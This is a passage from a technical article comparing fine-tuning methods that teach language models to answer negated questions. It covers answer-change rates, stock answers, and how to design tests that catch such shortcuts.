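| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 8.0% | 39.1% |
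| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 54.0% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 100.0% | 99.2% | 42.8% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 83.7% |

Direct preference optimization changed the answer most often, but many of its new answers were of the wrong type. Multiplying the first and third columns gives the share of PopQA questions for which the answer changed to another of the right type. This share was 43% for direct preference optimization and 54% for unlikelihood training, compared with 58% for the untrained model. Both methods therefore made the model worse at giving a suitable alternative.

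Unlikelihood training has no target answer, so it can push the model towards any answer except the original. Direct preference optimization specifies a preferred alternative, but it rewards only making that alternative more probable relative to the original answer. A model can do this by making the original much less probable, even if the alternative becomes less probable too.

Supervised fine-tuning changed answers about as often as Adaptive Logit Inversion Training and kept the right type of answer slightly more often, but it relied on a few stock answers. On PopQA, a single answer made up about 92% of the replies to a typical type of question. The random choice of alternatives probably contributed. When the answer had to be a city, for example, nothing in the question indicated which one to name, so the model could only learn which cities were common overall, and it gave the most probable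 one nearly every time.

A stock answer to negated questions fails when it matches the original answer, as do the favourite answers of untrained models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the answer change rate from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer differed from the most common answer to negated questions, but lowered it from 34.2% to 18.8% when the two were the same.

For Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, Yoon and colleagues report rates of 67.1% and 40.2% for these two groups. Those figures conflict with the table, which gives 96.6% for PopQA and 85.0% for the other sources, because the overall rate has to lie between the rates for the two groups. At least one of the results must be wrong or come from different questions. Until they explain the discrepancy, it is unclear how well the method works when the stock answer is the one to exclude.

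None of the methods greatly reduced performance elsewhere. The average score on four general tests of knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and following instructions was 78.0% before training and 77.0 to 78.0% after. Accuracy on the original questions changed by less than one percentage point.

The comparison covers one model trained on one source, and its outcome may depend on settings such as the low weight of 0.01 that Yoon and colleagues gave the unlikelihood loss. They did not include a prompt or a reasoning model, so we don't know whether asking the model to reason first would have done as well without training.

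### How to test a remedy

A low repetition rate alone does not show that a remedy works. Suppose a model can name the capitals of 100 countries but has learned to answer "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not the capital of a country. It gives the same answer to the original and negated questions only for France, so its repetition rate is 1%. Its answers to the negated questions are all cities, and 99% of them are correct. Only its diversity score, which is 0%, shows that it gives the same answer to every negated question.

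To find such stock answers, a tester can run the model on negated questions and note its most common answer for each type of question. This is best done after training, because training may replace one stock answer with another. The tester can then write more questions for which the stock answer is wrong. If it is "Paris", for example, they could ask "Which city is not home to the Louvre?" or "Which city does not contain the Eiffel Tower?"

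The test should include sources and cues that the model did not see in training. Yoon and colleagues tested the model on five new sources, where its answer change rate was about 12 points lower than on PopQA, but it had already seen all four of the cues in training. A stricter approach would be to train the model on "not" and "n't" and then test it on "by no means" or "other than". The sources should also include well-known facts, because Kim and colleagues found that models repeated answers more often when the questions were about popular people and things. For Llama 3.1, the repetition rate was 31 points higher in the most popular quarter than in the least popular.

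Tests also need to include the original questions and questions whose negation need not change the answer, such as "Who wrote a novel that did not win the Booker Prize?" The October 2026 benchmark leaves out questions of this second kind. A model trained on the remaining pairs could learn to change its answer whenever a question contains a negation cue, and the benchmark would not detect this.

Checking the answer type would have exposed the weakness of unlikelihood training in 2021, when "vain" counted as a success. The new answers also have to be true. Yoon and colleagues did not check this, so the 97% and 85% are not rates of correct answers. Truth is easiest to check in generated worlds such as PhantomWiki's, where a program can look up every fact about every person.

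Developers who fine-tune the model for another task should repeat these tests afterwards, because the treated BERT lost most of its advantage on negated examples after fine-tuning on a large dataset.
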